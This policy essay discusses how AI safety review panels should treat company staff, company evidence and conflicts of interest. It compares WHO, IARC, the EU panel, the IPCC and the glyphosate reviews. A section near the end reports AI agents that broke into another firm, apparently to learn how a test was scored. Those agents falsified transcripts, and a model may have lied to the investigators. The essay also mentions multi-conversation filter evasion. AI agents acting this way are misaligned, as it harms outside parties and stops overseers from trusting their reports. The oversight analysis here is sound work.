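### Peer review and current evidence

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues described the choice of sources as a dilemma. Relying on peer-reviewed work excludes the most current information, much of it proprietary, but admitting that information means losing the outside checks that make scientific reviews credible.

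Even research published without peer review can be slow. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. It covered models including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Developers had released newer models by the time a panel could use the index in 2026. A peer-reviewed paper on the same models might have appeared even later.

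The UK government's rule for the *International AI Safety Report* deals with part of the problem by letting the writers cite high-quality sources that haven't been peer reviewed, such as system cards and recent preprints. But they still can't cite a test that a developer has never published, and a system card is a company's account of its own product.

Suppose a peer-reviewed study found that last year's version of a developer's filter failed 25% of the time, and the developer says its unpublished tests of this year's version show a failure rate of 10%. The filter may have improved, or the developer may have reported only its best results. A panel that uses only the study may give an outdated failure rate, while one that uses only the developer's figure may repeat a number chosen to promote the product. Reporting both figures is better, but readers still won't know why they differ. To find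 out, the panel would need the full record of the developer's tests, or someone independent to repeat them.

Peer review is also a weaker safeguard against company influence than the dilemma implies, so a panel that accepts unreviewed company data gives up only some protection. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined social media papers in leading journals and found that almost half had industry ties. Peer reviewers usually judge what a paper reports without rerunning its experiments.

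### Scarce expertise

Most of the work in a review requires ordinary scientific skills, such as spotting a badly designed experiment or a sample that is too small, and many people at universities have them. Far fewer people outside companies have experience of training and running the largest models, because few other organisations can afford the computing power. The team that built a particular filter may be the only people who know how it behaves.

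Some of the expertise exists outside companies. In the survey of papers on natural language processing, roughly nine in ten papers with a company author also had an outside author. Those academics presumably learned something about how their colleagues in industry work, but working with a company may also give an academic the kind of tie that the panel is trying to avoid.

Experts also change jobs. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had already finalised the scores, and another member independently reviewed his contributions. This is only one case, but it shows that an expert can be independent when a project starts and work for a company it covers before the project ends. People also leave AI companies. A former employee may be able to explain how a developer tests its models without a current stake in the answer, if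 she has sold her shares and her contract lets her talk. But her knowledge will go out of date, perhaps within a year or two.

Giving companies seats on a panel would be an inefficient way to get knowledge about particular systems. An engineer from one developer may know a lot about large models in general, but she is unlikely to know why a competitor's filter fails. One employee from each of the 13 companies in the transparency index would take up almost a third of a 40-member panel, and any of them might work on the wrong part of their company's system. A panel could get more useful help by asking each company for the right engineer when a question comes up.

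The expertise of company staff is therefore a good reason for a panel to consult them, but a weaker reason to give them a say in its conclusions.

### Acting on the findings

A company may take a finding more seriously if its own people have argued over it. Those people will understand the finding better, and the company may find it awkward to dismiss a report that one of its senior scientists signed, much as officials find it hard to disown an IPCC summary.

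A proper test would compare companies' responses to reviews they helped write with their responses to similar reviews they did not help write. The history of the transparency index is suggestive, although the index does not make this comparison. In 2023 the researchers relied on already public information, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and spent several months discussing them with employees. The companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, and the average score rose to 58. Some companies set up internal processes for preparing their reports. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports again scored considerably higher than those that did not.

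Companies that already valued openness were probably more willing to take part, which would explain some of the difference. Not all the gains lasted. Meta's score fell by 29 points in 2025 and OpenAI's by 14, though the harder indicators may account for some of this. More importantly, the companies supplied information and could dispute their scores, but the researchers chose the indicators and did the scoring, so taking part may have made companies more open without giving them control of the conclusions.

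A company may also follow a rule readily because the rule requires little of it. On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that incidents affecting outsiders go on the framework's "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had been trying to develop a standard for its voluntary actions and should probably have consulted more people.

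By then, after public criticism from the Prime Minister, OpenAI had promised to notify affected organisations immediately and had told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. One case doesn't prove much, but it shows that a company can change its behaviour in response to a judgement it did not help to shape.

The same problem could affect the wording of a review. Suppose a panel finds that people can get past the filter by spreading a request over several conversations. An employee of the developer persuades the panel to add "in laboratory settings" to the finding, and the developer then welcomes the report and leaves the filter as it was. The developer has accepted the finding only because it no longer calls for any action. A review's main readers are also policymakers, so making it more acceptable to companies would not be worthwhile if governments trusted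 it less.

### Evidence and expertise without a say

The strongest reply to the argument for including companies is that a panel can use their evidence and expertise without giving them any power over its conclusions, for instance by inviting their engineers to speak as specialists. Australian officials did something similar after the Medicare breach. The Australian Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI for more context and helped arrange a call with its security team in San Francisco, but did not need to let OpenAI help write the government's assessment.

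The reply works well when the panel knows what it needs and the company is willing to provide it. For the filter, the panel could ask for the results of all ten batches, the wording of the test requests and the definition of a failure. An employee could add as much to those documents by answering questions about them as she would with a vote.

It works less well for tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words. An engineer might look at the test results and feel that the failure rate is too low, then realise after some discussion that all the requests were in English. She could not have put this in a written briefing, because she had not thought of it yet. This is a good reason to give specialists plenty of time with the panel, including time to discuss a draft. It also blurs the line between informing a conclusion and shaping it. If nobody on the panel understands the filter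 as well as she does, the members may adopt her view, and her lack of a vote won't matter much.

A panel may also not know what to ask for. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs, a review it began only after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a US technology firm, in July. No outsider could have requested the right record in June. A panel could ask every developer to list the incidents it has found but not published. If OpenAI had answered fully, that request would have revealed the Medicare breach in late August, but not in July. An employee on the panel might know that a useful set of records exists. That is a real advantage, but it applies only to her own company and only if she is free to mention the records.

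Companies can also stop cooperating. Fourteen submitted reports for the 2024 transparency index, but only seven did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that dropped out, so the researchers had to gather information on them independently. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, while Anthropic's fell by only five. AI21 Labs kept submitting reports but stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model. A panel that depends on voluntary disclosure could lose a company as a source between editions, perhaps just after criticising that company.

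A company might use this to bargain for a seat by offering its data in return. But a seat would not guarantee the data, since an employee who joins a panel as an individual usually can't commit her employer to releasing anything. The company could also stop sharing after she had joined, and the panel would then have a conflict of interest without the evidence it was meant to gain. A convener who refuses the bargain still has some leverage, because the panel can report that the company declined to provide its results and rely on other people's tests of the filter. A company that believes its filter works well should prefer sending the results to having the panel report that it declined.

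Legal duties to disclose would make panels less dependent on companies' goodwill. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Such a law would cover cases like the Medicare portal once a company had found them, but developers could still withhold the filter's test records and information about the capabilities of unreleased models.

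## Deciding which roles are open to people with industry ties

A convener who wants companies' evidence and expertise has to decide which roles company staff may fill and how to treat people with lesser ties to industry. Bodies in other fields have written rules on this. They differ mostly on who can be a panel member, and even the strictest allows companies to supply evidence.

### Existing rules, from strictest to most open

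Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the treaty's members adopted in 2008, recommend that governments not let anyone employed by the industry, or by "any entity working to further its interests", join an advisory group that sets health policy. They also recommend that officials deal with the companies "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" to regulate them. But under the guidelines, governments should also require the companies to submit information on production, marketing and lobbying, and should penalise false statements.

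The guidelines justify these rules by a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. An AI review can't start from that premise, because governments have asked it to find out how much harm AI does. But the guidelines also treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others, and that part does carry over to AI. A rule that covered only private firms would let in employees of a state-owned developer, who may have much the same stake as employees of private firms.

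The cancer agency IARC is less strict. Its best-known reviews, the Monographs, assess whether things such as chemicals can cause cancer. A working group of experts writes them, and IARC (2019) selects its members partly for "absence of conflicts of interest". An expert with critical knowledge and a serious conflict can attend only as an invited specialist. Invited specialists join the discussions and may help draft the section on how people are exposed to the substance, but they can't interpret the cancer data, chair a session or take part in the evaluation. Under this rule, an engineer from the company that developed the bioweapon filter could help write the paragraph on how many people use the chatbot, but not the one on whether the filter works.

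Companies can send observers to IARC's meetings. IARC does not let observers sit with the experts, even at lunch, or speak unless the chair invites them. They must stay silent during the evaluation. The American Chemistry Council, a trade body, complains that IARC "continues to relegate experts outside of academia or research institutes to observer status". The council is right that company scientists are rarely more than observers, but its complaint is a little unfair, since government scientists can be members too. IARC's *List of Participants* (2015) for its meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate includes one from the US Environmental Protection Agency, though he was unable to attend.

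The EU's scientific panel has a narrower rule. The EU AI Act requires members to show "independence from any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) bars experts from being "an employee of, or in a contractual relationship with" a provider from the day they apply until their term ends. The Commission's implementing regulation is worded slightly more loosely. It refers to relationships "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity", so it might allow a professor to keep a trivial contract.

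Candidates must also declare other interests, including jobs and research support from the past five years and current shareholdings above €10,000. A declared interest "does not automatically disqualify" anyone. The Commission can reject a candidate, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings, votes or drafting. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports that an earlier draft required candidates to have no conflicts of interest, and that the final version narrowed this to independence from providers.

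The Commission filled all 60 places under this rule. According to the European Commission, most of the experts work at universities, and the rest at organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. They include Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. The appointments are fairly good evidence that a convener can fill a large panel without current company employees, though it is too early to judge the panel's work. Companies have places on a separate Advisory Forum, whose 174 members also include people from universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

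With the support of a third of its members, the EU panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most reviews lack this power. A review that depends on companies' goodwill may lose more by keeping their employees out.

The IPCC is the most open of the four. Under its procedures, author teams should reflect "the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and backgrounds", and no type of employer disqualifies an author, though authors are subject to a conflict-of-interest policy. Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil and Mustafa Babiker of Saudi Aramco were both lead authors on the IPCC's 2018 special report on global warming of 1.5°C. The report still found, against the interests of oil companies, that limiting warming to that level would require cutting carbon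 dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030.

Two employees among 91 authors and review editors could not easily have changed that finding, especially as outsiders could check the studies behind it. But an AI company's employee might be the only panel member who has seen the evidence for a claim about her company's model. The IPCC's experience is therefore more reassuring about chapters that rest on public research than about a chapter on one company's filter.

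### Proposals for the UN panel

In 2025 governments negotiated the rules for the UN's AI panel, and outside groups sent them very different advice on membership.

The Global Digital Justice Forum's bar on "industry-backed actors", in CADE's wording, would cover more than company employees. It could also exclude a professor with a company grant or a civil society organisation that takes donations from a developer. A convener who adopted the phrase would have to say how much money counts as backing.

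The most detailed plan came from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended that a central committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government write the annual report. Former employees of companies and governments could join the committee, but current employees and consultants paid significant sums could not. Taken literally, the rule might also exclude professors at state universities, who are government employees in many countries.

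Industry and civil society organisations would each have their own advisory council. The industry council would include both large developers and small firms. Each council would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on its draft. A council could also add a footnote to the report if its members agreed unanimously. Footnotes from the industry council would probably be rare, because companies that sell access to their models disagree about a lot with companies that give theirs away.

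Morse and colleagues proposed four working groups below the committee, each with 15 to 20 people and no more than three members who have outside ties. The paper's summary applies this limit to ties with industry, while the body applies it to ties with "industry and/or civil society". Under the second version, people with either kind of tie would compete for the same three places in each group.

How well a cap of three works depends on how the group makes decisions. In a group of 18 that needed a two-thirds majority, 12 votes would approve a sentence and seven would block it, so three people could do neither alone. But Morse and colleagues wanted the working groups to decide by consensus, which could let one person hold up a sentence. Their safeguard is the central committee, which would approve working group reports by a two-thirds majority. A convener who copied the cap but not the committee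 would get much less protection.

Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025), in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, put more weight on the selection process. They suggested a panel of 35 to 50 experts, with an independent ethics committee to check candidates for conflicts of interest. Companies and civil society organisations would take part in a public consultation on the selection. The submission does not explicitly ban company employees, so whether they could serve would depend largely on the ethics committee.

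Governments settled for disclosure rather than a ban on company employees, so the four members from US technology firms could join.

### Why two reviews disagreed about glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. In March 2015 an IARC working group met for eight days and classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".

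One obvious difference is that EFSA used unpublished company studies, while IARC generally uses only research that anyone can read. EU law requires manufacturers to submit safety studies when they seek approval for a pesticide, and regulators assess them whether or not a journal has published them. IARC's working group knew about some of the company studies because Greim and colleagues (2015), one of whom worked for Monsanto, had summarised 14 long-term studies in rats and mice. The group decided that the summary and its supplementary tables gave too little detail to evaluate the studies.

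Another common explanation is that IARC asked about hazard and the regulators asked about risk. IARC defines a hazard as something capable of causing cancer, and risk as the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. For a chatbot, the hazard question is whether it can give useful help with a biological weapon. The risk question is how likely that help is to lead to harm, given the chatbot's filter and its users. Both answers can be right, because something capable of causing harm may still be very unlikely to do so in practice.

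Comparing four assessments helps distinguish between the two explanations. The last two rows show assessments by a joint panel of the UN's food agency and the WHO on pesticide residues, and by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which classifies chemicals.

| Assessment | Question | Unpublished company studies | Conclusion on cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, March 2015 | Hazard | Generally excluded | Probably carcinogenic |
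| EFSA, November 2015 | Hazard, then risk | Included | Unlikely to be a hazard |
| FAO/WHO panel, May 2016 | Risk from food | Included | Unlikely to be a risk |
| ECHA, March 2017 | Hazard | Included | Evidence does not justify classifying it as a carcinogen |

The difference between hazard and risk can reconcile IARC's conclusion with the FAO/WHO panel's, but it can't explain why IARC disagreed with ECHA, which considered only hazard, or with EFSA, whose conclusion was also about hazard.

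The choice of evidence probably explains part of the disagreement. Benbrook (2019) compared the tests for genetic damage from glyphosate that IARC used with those used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reached a similar conclusion to EFSA's. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished, company-commissioned studies, 99% of which found no damage. IARC relied mostly on published studies, about 70% of which found damage. Benbrook has been a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, but the contrast is too large to dismiss for that reason.

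The gap doesn't show which studies were right. Companies may have commissioned tests that were unlikely to find damage, or journals may have preferred to publish positive results. The studies also often tested different substances. IARC gave a lot of weight to research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals, while the regulators mainly assessed pure glyphosate. An AI panel could have the same problem if it compared a developer's tests of the filter alone with outsiders' tests of the whole chatbot.

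Reviewers also disagreed about evidence that both sides had. In a company study from 1983, which IARC could use because US regulators had made the details public, researchers fed male mice glyphosate at different doses. They found malignant kidney tumours in:

- none of 49 mice that received no glyphosate
- none of 49 on the low dose
- one of 50 on the middle dose
- two of 50 on the high dose.

IARC tested for a trend across all four groups and got a p-value of 0.037, below the conventional limit of 0.05. Comparing only the high-dose group with the untreated group gives a much weaker result. If glyphosate had no effect and two of the 99 mice in these two groups developed tumours, both would be in the high-dose group about 25% of the time. The trend result is also fragile, because IARC used an approximation that works poorly for so few tumours. An exact calculation gives about 0.063. IARC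 gave weight to the trend because this type of tumour is rare in mice. The European regulators were unconvinced, partly because the high-dose group received an extremely large dose and direct comparisons between groups were not significant.

Access to more data didn't settle the argument. In *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* (2016), Portier and more than 90 other scientists used the regulators' own account of the company studies to argue that those studies strengthened the case against glyphosate. EFSA disagreed. The choice of evidence and the way reviewers weighed it both seem to have mattered, and the difference between hazard and risk seems to have mattered much less than people often claim. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, because no group repeated IARC's assessment with the company studies added and nothing else changed.

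The rule on published research also excluded evidence that no company owned. Aaron Blair, a retired US National Cancer Institute scientist who chaired the working group, knew of unpublished data from a large US government study of farmers and others who apply pesticides. The data showed no clear link between glyphosate and cancer. Blair testified that they would have lowered the group's estimate of the risk, Reuters reported in 2017. An updated analysis of more than 54,000 people, published only after the classification, again found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that had most concerned IARC.

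IARC has since begun to consider unpublished company studies that come through regulators. The studies have to become public, with enough detail for the working group to assess their quality and check for selective reporting. An AI developer that released only three of its ten test batches would probably fail that check.

### The invited specialist and the observer

The glyphosate meeting had one invited specialist, Christopher Portier, who later led the 2016 critique of EFSA. He was a retired US government scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group. IARC treated this work as a conflict of interest and disclosed it publicly. The invited specialist role is therefore not only for people with industry ties.

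Critics of the classification argued that Portier had too much influence. He had chaired the advisory group that recommended glyphosate for review, and after the meeting he became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto. IARC replied that he had neither drafted the assessment nor taken part in the evaluation. Both sides could be right, since someone can influence a decision without having a vote. Outsiders can't settle the matter because IARC doesn't release its working drafts, which it says would give a misleading impression of the final consensus.

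Two changes would make the role of invited specialist easier to defend. A panel could publish a short record of what each specialist told it, while keeping its members' discussions private. It could also ask specialists not to take paid work on the subject until the report is out. IARC now asks this of working group members, but its request doesn't mention invited specialists.

Monsanto also had an observer at the meeting, the epidemiologist Tom Sorahan of the University of Birmingham. According to emails that emerged in later lawsuits, he told the company that the meeting had followed IARC's procedures. His account is especially useful to a convener because he attended for the company that the decision went against. This is a good argument for admitting observers from AI companies, even if they never speak.

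The regulators' process had a different weakness. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment drafted the report that EFSA reviewed. In 2019 Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, who works for an environmental group that opposes glyphosate, analysed the report for members of the European Parliament. They found that in the chapters assessing published health studies, the institute had copied about half of the text from the manufacturers' application. The institute replied that regulators routinely keep an applicant's wording when they have checked it and agree. That may be true, but it effectively turned a supplier of evidence into a drafter. An AI panel could do the same by pasting a developer's description of its filter into a chapter.

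### A mixed group that wrote ethics guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Members came from companies such as Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, from universities, and from civil society organisations such as Access Now (a digital rights group) and BEUC (a federation of consumer groups). The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. The group's first task was to write ethics guidelines, which involved deciding what people ought to do with AI more than reviewing evidence.

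Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was by his own count one of only four ethicists in the group. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and government systems that score citizens.

Metzinger described what happened next in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an April 2019 article in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. Ala-Pietilä asked him whether they could take out the word "non-negotiable". Many of the industry members, and others who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines refer to "critical concerns" instead.

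There are several replies to this. Metzinger himself called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, although he was not proud of the compromise. Luciano Floridi, another philosopher in the group, welcomed them in Nature Machine Intelligence. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act later prohibited some kinds of social scoring. Someone could reasonably argue that bans belonged in the policy recommendations rather than in voluntary guidelines.

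The later ban weakens the claim that industry members got their way, but it doesn't explain why they objected so strongly to the phrase. It is also hard to know how much their employers' interests mattered. Bergmann worked for a company and helped write the red lines, but some of the people who wanted softer language didn't work for one. Metzinger's article is one participant's account, and nobody knows what a group without company employees would have written.

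The risk is probably smaller in an evidence review, where members must defend their wording with studies. But changing the wording to "critical concerns" is the same kind of edit as changing "fails" to "can fail in laboratory settings". The case is a good reason to keep company employees out of the discussion when a panel settles its wording, and to be at least as strict about the chair as about the other members.

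### Assigning roles

The simplest procedure is to start with the roles that have the least power over the text and give a person more power only if the review needs it.

1. Supplier of evidence: open to everyone. A company's stake is a reason to check its data, not to refuse it.
2. External reviewer: open to anyone who declares their interests, as long as the panel is free to reject the comments.
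3. Observer: open to a few people from companies and from groups that disagree with them. IARC's rules on silence and lobbying would work well here.
4. Invited specialist: open to someone with a conflict of interest if the panel can write down a question that it can't answer well without her. She should leave before the members settle the answer.
5. Panel member: closed to anyone who works for an AI company, has a personal contract with one, or owns shares in one. The convener should judge other ties individually.
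6. Secretariat: closed to the same people, because its staff handle the text every day.
7. Funder: closed to a company paying on its own. It might contribute to a pool with many donors if it has no say over staff, topics or renewal.

The rule in step 5 is stricter than the EU's, which leaves shareholdings to the Commission's judgement. The Commission filled its panel, which suggests that a convener can set a firm rule, at least on employment, and still find enough experts. A smaller country might struggle to do so, and could recruit abroad before making exceptions.

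Suppose three people want to join the panel that will assess the filter. The first is an engineer who works for the filter's developer. The second is a professor whose laboratory has a three-year grant of €300,000 from the developer. The third left the developer a year ago and still owns €500,000 of its shares. Existing rules and proposals would treat them quite differently.

| Rule or proposal | Engineer | Professor with a grant | Former employee with shares |
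|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidelines, if they covered AI | Barred | Barred if she works to further the company's interests | Her old job is no bar; a government official would have to sell the shares |
| IARC | Invited specialist at most | IARC decides after she declares the grant | IARC decides after she declares the shares |
| EU panel, under the European Commission's call | Barred | Eligible unless the grant is a contract with her; restrictions possible | Eligible unless she still has a contract; refusal or restrictions possible |
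| Morse and colleagues | Working group only, within the cap of three | Depends on whether the grant is a "significant indirect" tie | Her old job is no bar; the shares might be |
| IPCC | Eligible, subject to its conflict-of-interest policy | Same | Same |

The engineer is the easiest case. She can't join the panel or the secretariat, but she can comment on the draft, and she should be an invited specialist if the panel needs to know why the filter fails in some languages. If a convener made an exception for her because they admired her work, the next company would ask for one too.

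The professor's case is harder to decide. If the university signed the grant agreement, she may have no contract of her own with the developer, so a rule about contracts might miss the tie. The grant still matters if it pays for her students and she hopes to renew it. If it is a small part of her laboratory's income, she could be a panel member but leave the chapter on filters to others. If it is most of her income, she should be an invited specialist. The convener should also look at the panel as a whole, because five professors who depend on the same developer could bias it even if each passed the test alone.

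The former employee probably has the largest direct financial stake of the three, yet a rule based only on current jobs would let her in. If a harsh verdict on the filter cut the developer's value by 5%, she would lose €25,000, while the engineer's salary might not change. The obvious solution is for her to sell her shares before she joins. She would then be a strong candidate, as long as no agreement with her old employer stops her from criticising it.

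She may be unable to sell her shares, because shareholders in a private company often need its permission to sell. In that case she should be an invited specialist, even though the restriction isn't her fault. Controlling when she can sell also gives the developer some power over her, which is another reason she shouldn't help decide the verdict on its filter.

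## Getting evidence from companies and checking it

A panel without company employees still needs evidence from companies, so the convener has to find a way to get it and then decide how much of it to believe.

### Routes into a review

| Route | What the panel gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Published system cards and risk reports | Evidence at once, which any reader can look up | The developer picks the tests and the wording |
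| Voluntary answers to a common questionnaire | Answers it can compare across companies | Companies can skip questions or answer vaguely |
| Trusted intermediary | Findings from data that the panel never has to hold | Detail, and some of the reader's ability to check |
| Outside evaluator with access | Answers to questions the developer has not published on | Time; the developer usually sets the scope and can redact |
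| Legal compulsion | Answers backed by fines | Only a regulator can use it, and much of what it learns stays confidential |

A published document can be accurate and still mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, which Anthropic showed to METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A panel that quoted the public sentence would have been accurate, but many readers would have taken it to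 mean well short of double.

The G7 countries created the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs. Developers who volunteer all answer the same questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. The Future of Life Institute, a civil society organisation that works on AI risk, has also surveyed companies, and its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) shows how uneven the answers can be. Asked about outside testing before release, OpenAI named government institutes in the US and UK and three private evaluators. Another company said that it preferred not to name its evaluators, so a panel would not know whom to contact.

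A panel that writes its own questions should ask for lists and numbers. A request like "Describe how you test the filter" makes it easy for a developer to reply with general reassurance. If the panel asks for the date, size and failure rate of every batch, the developer can hide a bad result only by leaving out rows, which is harder to explain later.

A trusted intermediary is a body that receives confidential company data, checks or aggregates it, and passes on what a review may use. Government AI institutes are obvious candidates. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that in August 2024 both companies agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its US counterpart, so institutes can exchange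 information without making it public.

These agreements are voluntary, and Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, asked what would happen if an institute found a safety problem. She also noted that a year after OpenAI pledged to give the UK institute models before launch, it was unclear whether it had given any. An institute is also part of a government that may want AI investment. If the same government runs the review's secretariat, as the UK does for the *International AI Safety Report*, it would be involved in both producing the evidence and editing the review.

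Non-profits can also act as intermediaries. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control. An intermediary could similarly collect every developer's full results on filters and tell the panel that failure rates ranged from, say, 4% to 15%. Companies would find that easier to accept than publication under their own names, but it would be little use to a policymaker who wants to know about one particular chatbot.

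Legal compulsion is the only way to get evidence from companies that does not depend on their goodwill. The European Commission has been able to make binding information requests since August 2026, when its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect. A request states what the developer must supply and by when. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The penalty for incomplete information matters most, because a developer can publish three good batches out of ten without breaking any rule, but could be fined for sending only those three in reply to a request for all ten.

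The Commission has to protect trade secrets in what it receives, so it can't simply forward the ten batches to a UN panel. Other reviews will benefit mainly from what it publishes, or from what developers choose to release because they have already had to compile it. From January 2028, Illinois will instead require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An audit summary will probably not contain a filter's failure rate, but a panel would at least learn from it whom to ask.

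### What METR could see at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate from inside its offices. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually frank about the terms they worked under.

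The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents' reasoning had been, whether they had worked together and whether they had tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI asked for the one on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement left out the questions policymakers would probably have most wanted answered: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were any good. But a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, as METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and this one began with a two-day visit.

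OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. By the end, it had given them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. They also couldn't search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

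OpenAI began with about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then added about 200. To see what was missing, METR took random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It found the agent for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then used a simple search, which it explained to the investigators, to collect about 1,200 transcripts that partly overlapped with the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and believed they had found the agent behind six more.

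OpenAI may not have been hiding anything, since it had assembled the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. That is a reasonable way to investigate an attack, but it doesn't produce a representative sample. METR found the gap because it could compare the transcripts with a second record. A panel could do the same with the bioweapon filter by asking for the server log of all test requests and looking up a random 100 of them in the released batches. If the developer had released three of ten equal batches, about 70 of the 100 would be missing.

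The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

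The investigators still learned much that outsiders could not have, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public. For example, it limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had over a hundred. METR could describe the terms of its access, and it stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text noted.

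METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. It can afford to refuse fees because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But OpenAI commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR admits in a footnote that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A convener should still take the footnote seriously, because an evaluator can feel this pressure even with a good contract and no financial tie to the company.

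### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, but on very different terms.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
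| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records; OpenAI chooses which staff they interview | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
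| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings for both OpenAI and the public |

The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which also reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. For OpenAI, the table draws on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's terms as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

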